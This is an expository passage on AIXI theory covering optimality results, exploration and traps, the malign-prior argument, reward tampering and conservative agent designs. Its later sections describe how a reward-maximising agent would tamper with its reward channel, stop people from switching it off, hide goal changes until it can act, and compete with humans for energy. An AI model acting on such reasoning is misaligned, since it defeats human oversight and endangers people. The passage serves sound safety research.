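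Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal holds for any choice of universal Turing machine, but it turned out not to distinguish AIXI from other policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose some policy did at least as well as always doing nothing in every environment, and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that point and 0 forever otherwise. The supposedly better policy does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any policy, even an uncomputable one, since the environment needs to store only one history and one action.

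Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that every remaining optimality result for it was either trivial or dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as optimal, but only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior.

Some guarantees still hold for narrower tasks. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if its effective horizon grows without limit and its prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which every state remains reachable from every other. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake, and the growing horizon gives it time to use what it learns.

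AIXI also succeeds at predicting a sequence of bits if it looks only one step ahead. With a long horizon, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that guesses only every third bit correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. With a horizon of 1, once AIXI can foresee that the policy's next guess is wrong, it loses nothing by making the other guess, and the reward it receives refutes H.

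### Can a better prior or a teacher solve the problem?

One response is to exclude unnatural machines. Müller had already tried to define them, starting from the idea that they are hard to imitate. His rigged machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs all million bits of the string to imitate the rigged one. Müller therefore studied a random walk between machines. After a universal machine reads a random bit, it processes the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. If the share of time spent at each machine converged, these shares would give natural weights for the machines.

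Müller proved that the weights do not settle. There is an endless chain of machines, each imitating the next with a probability ever closer to 1, so the walk can go down the chain and never return. Some restricted sets of machines have stable weights, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller argued that every other approach would also leave some ambiguity, because nothing determines which string should stand for which object.

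Leike and Hutter considered requiring short compilers in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine. This only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. It also might not exclude dogmatic priors, because imitating a dogmatic machine requires a description of its policy, and a policy such as "always take A" has a short description.

AIXI's reasoning here is defensible. The choice of machine encodes beliefs about the world, and if the world really did punish deviation forever, sticking to the policy would be right. But this defence gives up much of the appeal of a universal prior, which was supposed to work without the designer knowing anything about the world.

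Operators could also begin with a teaching phase in which they override AIXI's actions, since AIXI learns from whatever path it takes. In the example, forcing it to take B once would be enough, because a reward of 1 refutes H. But a different prior could favour an environment that behaves normally for a million steps and then starts to punish deviation, and a million steps of teaching would provide no evidence against it. Teaching therefore helps only if the prior is already reasonable enough for the operators to know when to stop.

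### Exploration and traps

Leike and Hutter traced the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, before it has learned enough to overcome the bias in its prior. Several researchers have therefore designed agents that explore more than they would if they only maximized expected reward.

These agents aim for asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent's expected future reward with the best achievable from the same history. The strong form requires the gap between the two to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak form requires this only of the gap's average over time. AIXI cannot achieve the strong form with any prior, because no deterministic policy can.

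BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, explores in bursts whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a gradually falling threshold. It achieves weak asymptotic optimality whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior, provided its effective horizon does not grow too fast. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality if its horizon is bounded.

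Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the method's expected gap shrinks to zero whatever the prior.

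In the dogmatic example, H has 91% of the weight. Suppose the true environment has half of the remaining 9%. Each draw then has about a 4.5% chance of selecting it, and when it is selected, the agent tries B and discovers that H is false. The chance that none of 100 draws selects it is about 1%.

This exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a class of slot-machine problems where one arm always gives a reward of almost 1, another gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. The agent does not know which arm gives 1. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 steps and a safe arm that gives 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe arm every time and loses 10 in total. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and loses about 500.

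A worse danger is a trap, a situation with low rewards and no way out. If the environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets mild conditions, the average reward Thompson sampling loses per step falls to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, explains that no agent can guarantee this in general environments because of traps. Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid them. Once an agent is caught, every action is equally bad, so any action counts as optimal. Before that, it has to investigate every trap in case there is something valuable inside.

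Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem supporting this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assumed that the true environment offers no way to receive close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Under this assumption, an agent that achieves the strong form must keep trying everything. Any event, including the agent's own destruction, either eventually happens or the agent permanently loses every recognisable opportunity to cause it. For example, if each attempt carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

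Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it survives only because it can no longer destroy itself. They compare this to a mental hospital that has to keep pens away from patients. An agent that acts in the real world would lose much of its ability under such a restriction.

Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability of a handover falls to zero over time. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. In a small test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it beat both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover a good strategy that its mentor doesn't try. Its safety while exploring also depends on the mentor's judgement.

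### An agent without a model of the world

All of these agents predict how the environment will respond to their actions. Kim and Lee introduced AIQI in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), an agent that instead predicts its own future reward directly from the history and a possible next action. It does no planning and takes the action with the highest predicted future reward, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

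Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's gap eventually stays within any chosen margin, with probability 1. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, has this guarantee for margins below ¼. If the margin is 0.1 and each reward counts 10% less than the one before, the proof allows a random action in at most one step in 1,000. The exploration rate must not fall to zero too quickly. An agent that explored with probability 1/t at step t could miss an opportunity that appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

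The main assumption, called a grain of truth, is that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct distribution of its future rewards, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour. Reflective oracles can satisfy this condition, so the result applies to an idealised agent and does not show that a practical learner will succeed. The main proof also assumes that rewards lose value at a constant rate, although Kim and Lee extend the proof to faster discounting. They use the same technique to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI with random exploration, without the unjustified assumptions in the original 2023 proof.

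AIQI can do worse than AIXI when it learns from a history that another policy generated. It learns the value of each action under that policy, which may differ from the action's value under a better policy. In some cases, AIXI learns to act optimally from such a history while AIQI remains far from optimal. AIQI is also no safer than AIXI around traps. It never stops taking some actions at random, so if a fatal action is always available, it will eventually take it.

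### Could agents inside the prior manipulate its predictions?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a separate concern about the universal prior in 2016. Because its weights ignore running time, a short program can simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that someone elsewhere uses the prior for important decisions. They could simulate that person's world, predict it accurately for a long time, and then change the predictions at a crucial moment to get an outcome they want. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, guessed that specifying such a universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, far fewer than the million or more bytes of observations that would precede an important decision. The blogger nostalgebraist objected in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside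 a program could not calculate it or simulate someone who uses it. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, came to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, partly because Solomonoff's prior does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. But the beings would have to evolve fairly early in a simple universe, have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, but nobody has proved it either way.

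## What AIXI implies about reward, and whether trained systems resemble it (2011 to 2026)

AIXI maximises the numbers it receives as rewards, whatever produces them. Its designers may intend the numbers to measure success at some task, but the task does not appear in the equation. If AIXI can get more reward by interfering with the process that delivers reward, it will, which researchers call reward tampering. Since 2011 they have used AIXI to work out when an agent would tamper and which design changes might prevent it. They still disagree about whether the results apply to neural networks trained with rewards.

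### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its environment and can rewrite the agent's percepts. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. At first the box passes percepts through unchanged.

An AIXI-like agent that is sure the box exists will program it to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. A less certain agent has to consider what it would lose if there were no box. Let P be the probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since no world pays more than 1 per step. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

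$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work brings 0.5 per step, the threshold is two thirds. As honest work approaches the maximum reward, the threshold approaches certainty.

Replacing the reward with another goal does not necessarily help. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations will use the box to produce them, and an agent that tries to predict its percepts will use it to produce a predictable sequence. Both stop observing the world, whereas the reward-maximising agent only has to change its reward and can still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau compared four agents, and only the knowledge-seeking one avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from data it has written itself.

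Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. They considered a simplified case in which the only possible change turns the agent into a program that always does the same thing and receives no reward. They argued that, with the box set to 1, a reward-maximising agent loses reward only if its code changes, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive. Daniel Dewey argued in the same year that an agent rewarded by people would try to replace them with a mechanism that rewards it more reliably.

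### The number on the box and the number in the camera

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already discovered the delusion box. Michael Cohen (then a doctoral student at Oxford), Hutter and Michael Osborne explained how an agent would discover one in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their example avoids the familiar problem of choosing a bad measure of success by assuming a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

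In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen described two hypotheses that explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward is the number on the box in the distal model and the number the camera records in the proximal model. For AIXI, these could be two programs that simulate the same world but read the reward from different places in it.

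The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the test costs one step's reward. If the proximal model is true, the agent can leave the paper there and earn 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. With m steps left and a probability p that the proximal model is true, the test pays if

$$0.4\,p\,(m-1) > 0.6$$

With p at 1% and 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is about 4, so the agent runs the test. With ten steps left, the gain is only 0.036, so it does not. If the proximal program is 20 bits longer than the distal one, p is about one in a million, and the agent runs the test only if more than about 1.6 million steps remain.

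The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent maximises the number its camera sees and no longer has a reason to improve the world.

The calculation leaves out how people would respond. If they saw the paper, they would switch the agent off, and it would lose all later reward. Cohen therefore expects an advanced agent to tamper visibly only when it can stop people from interfering. An interviewer suggested that the agent could more easily overwrite the reward in its own memory. Cohen replied that people could still shut it down, so it would need to secure the computer as well.

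The agent would keep protecting the camera even when it was fairly safe, because raising the chance of uninterrupted reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% still increases the expected total reward. In an essay that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter noted that the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. It would compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy they need to grow food.

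The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs little compared with the reward at stake.
5. Its possible actions include some way of gaining enough power to secure the reward.
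6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the first two by construction, at least for hypotheses that a program can express. The third matters most, because without it the agent never runs the test, but it does not hold for every AIXI. The choice of universal Turing machine can make the distal program shorter by any number of bits, or favour a program that punishes tampering forever, just as a dogmatic prior favours programs that punish deviation from a policy.

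The third assumption also depends on the task. Cohen thinks it fails for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that describes a planet, a computer on it and a way to influence that computer through pawn moves. An agent whose work requires understanding cameras and computers already has most of what it needs to express the proximal model.

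Training might create the missing bias. The operators could cover the camera themselves and press a button to signal that the resulting rewards do not count. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complex than the original proximal model. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether many such steps could make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider.

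### Agents designed to leave the signal alone

Cohen recommends designing agents that violate at least one of the six assumptions. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) targets the fifth with a variant of AIXI that works in a sealed room. A human operator sits inside, asks it questions and rewards its answers. The agent counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing from a plan whose benefits would come outside the room. It may still flatter or deceive the operator. Everyone else benefits only from what the operator understood and can explain, and the arrangement's safety depends on the room actually being sealed.

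Another approach replaces the reward signal with a utility function, a rule for how good an outcome is. Bill Hibbard argued in 2012 that an agent with some prior knowledge of its environment would not tamper if its designers defined utility in terms of its internal model of the world. Such an agent could value what the magic box displays, and its model would predict that covering the camera leaves the display unchanged. But the designers would have to find the display in the model, and AIXI's models are arbitrary programs that don't label the part representing a display, let alone human welfare.

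Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead assigned a utility to every possible history. They proved that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that what happens in the distant future barely affects utility. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent can collect a single reward of 1 − 1/t at any step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

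The theorem does not rule out tampering. A history contains only actions and percepts, so a utility function over histories can give a high value to faked observations, as the utility function of Ring and Orseau's observation-seeking agent did. Wyeth and Hutter's result lets researchers state many more goals precisely, but they still have to find a safe one.

A general utility function also has to handle programs that stop printing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which each step counts half as much as the one before. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the percepts end before the reward arrives. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If the end of the percepts means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3. But the missing probability, the 50% not assigned to any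 next percept, could instead represent ignorance about what comes next. An agent that assumes the lowest possible reward from then on, which is 1 here, values always choosing action 2 at 4/3 and prefers it. The two interpretations give the same values if the lowest possible reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability really is a chance of death.

Dewey proposed agents that start unsure of their utility function and learn it from evidence that their designers specify. Cohen argues that the same ambiguity returns if the evidence is human behaviour. The agent might infer that people act to achieve good outcomes, or that they act so that recordings of human-like behaviour enter the agent's computer. An agent that adopted the second hypothesis would have a reason to seize the computer.

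Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, kept the reward and changed how the agent plans. Their agent considers its models of the world from most to least probable, keeping each one until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest.

Suppose the agent gives the distal model a probability of 0.6, the proximal model 0.3, and a third model 0.1. All three predict a reward of 0.6 per step if the agent leaves the camera alone. If it covers the camera, they predict 0.6, 1 and 0 respectively. The expected reward from covering the camera is then 0.66 per step, so an AIXI with these beliefs would cover it. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps all three models, assigns covering the camera a value of 0, and leaves it alone. With β at 0.8, it drops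 the third model and values both actions at 0.6.

An agent this cautious would explore very little on its own, so, like Mentee, it can hand control to a mentor. At each step it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor, as in Thompson sampling. It hands over control if the mentor's expected reward under these models exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Each demonstration gives the agent evidence about the effects of the mentor's actions.

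Like Mentee, the agent is guaranteed to eventually match its mentor while deferring to it less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also proved that, for any event within a chosen class of complexity, some value of β makes it very likely that the agent never causes that event for the first time. The designers don't need to know how to describe the event. The theorem covers wiping out humanity, which has never happened, provided the agent's models include the true environment and β is high enough.

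The mentor may still cause the event, after which the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it too. The agent's caution can also keep it from new actions that would have been beneficial, and its calculations are in general intractable. Cohen saw a practical counterpart in RAMBO, a system by Marc Rigter and colleagues that learns from a fixed set of data. RAMBO trains one neural network to find a policy with high reward, and another to find a model of the world that fits the data but gives that policy a low reward. Cohen thought a larger version could plausibly be safe, but he would rather developers only trained systems to imitate people.

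### Does a trained system pursue reward?

All these designs respond to an agent that, by definition, maximises reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target" of trained systems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust a network's weights, and the network need not receive the reward as an input. Cohen's interviewer compared this to breeding from whichever dog in a litter performs best, which changes how later dogs behave without making any of them want to be selected.

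Cohen answered that some tasks require a system to work out its goal as it goes. An agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should achieve. The agent can interfere with that observation even if nobody calls it reward. He also doubted that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

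Turner's supporters might say that a chess program wants to win at chess. In Cohen's terminology, the program is certain that reward comes from winning. He thinks both descriptions fit the same system, but that his makes clear that the system needs an enormous bias against other hypotheses about the source of reward. This turns much of the disagreement into a question about the third assumption, but does not settle whether training networks on broad tasks produces such a bias.

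Human evolution looks like a counterexample to Cohen's view, since natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people do not aim to do so. Cohen replied that evolution is slow, acts only on lives that people have actually lived, and has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can generate imagined situations in which an old proxy fails and correct the system in advance. This is a reason to expect training to optimise better than evolution did, though it applies fully only if the training covers those situations.

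The same issue came up in March 2026 in the comments on Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. Wyeth had argued that AIXI suits modern AI because it combines a largely opaque learned predictor with a search for reward. He conceded that reinforcement learning trains behaviour without exposing any explicit planning. A commenter objected that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", the problem of ensuring that a trained system adopts the goal its training was meant to give it. AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so the model leaves out the training process that could produce a wrong goal.

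Wyeth replied that AIXI has at least an analogue of the problem. It must learn how its environment generates rewards, and a bad prior can leave it with a false belief that it never tests. It would then still maximise expected reward, but from outside it may look like a system that learned the wrong goal. Wyeth acknowledged that trained systems differ, since nobody can be sure they are trying to maximise reward.

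He expects the difference to shrink. Companies want systems that work on long tasks and keep learning, and such systems may receive many rewards during a single task. Developers could also show them the rewards directly. Wyeth described three ways in which a system might nevertheless stop pursuing reward:

- Deployment might no longer connect rewards to learning in the way that training did.
- The system might come to understand itself differently, stop caring about reward and hide the change until it could act.
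- It might have pursued a proxy from the start, which matched reward until circumstances changed.

Discussions with Cohen had made Wyeth less worried about the second possibility and especially the third. Developers reward a capable system across a very wide range of tasks and conditions. Wyeth asked why a new date or an odd prompt would break such a system's pursuit of reward but not its abilities. One answer is that a system can use the same knowledge and planning to pursue a different goal, so a change of goal need not make it less competent. Wyeth was unsure whether a superintelligence would have to generalise well enough to pursue reward as AIXI does. He added that results about AIXI will at best hold for real systems in the limit, which led him to think more about controlling AI than about giving it the right values.

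### An upper bound and a research programme

Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth all contributed to *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind report that instead uses AIXI as the upper end of a scale based on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. No computable system can reach that end. The scale starts with human-level AI, followed by superintelligence, which is a system that beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

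Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, the report compares a trained model with an AIXI that has received the same training data. A specialised network may do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually does better as the tests cover more of the computable environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI's performance is an upper bound on the reward a system could obtain across environments, and it doesn't show whether a system below that bound pursues reward.

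The report also gives a partial argument that current methods lead towards the bound. Training a large model to predict text resembles a limited form of Solomonoff's method, and adding planning would bring the system closer to AIXI. How far models learn to plan during reinforcement learning is an open question. The report calls its theoretical arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and grants that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

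AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth helped start in July 2026, depends more heavily on this connection. It plans to study risks in variants of AIXI, test the predictions on agents built from language models, and adapt Cohen's cautious designs for practical use. Its founders believe that agents which keep learning over long horizons become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but they admit in their announcement that this claim "needs to be made more rigorous". They do not know how closely such agents would approach AIXI or by what path, partly because it is unclear how limited computing power changes a system's preference for simple hypotheses. Even if real systems never came close to AIXI, Wyeth thinks it would still be useful as the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

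A commenter on the announcement agreed that one could define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but saw little reason to think that ordinary training produces one. Developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want. AIXI's problem includes only the reward number, so on this view it is unsurprising that AIXI ignores the intention behind it. People know that they perceive the world through their senses, yet they still learn what others want. Developers also favour methods that convey intent well. They first train models on human data, then reward them in short episodes through a fairly secure channel, and they have reason to keep doing so as long as it works.

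This objection weakens the case that developers will drift towards AIXI by accident. It has less force against the 2022 argument, which applies to any system that meets the six assumptions, whatever its developers meant by the reward. Rejecting systems that visibly misread the signal may not help, because an agent of the kind Cohen describes would avoid visible tampering until it could win. To make progress, the commenter proposed constructing a series of agents that begins with today's short episodes, gets steadily better at learning what people want, and ends with an agent that ignores their intentions as AIXI does.
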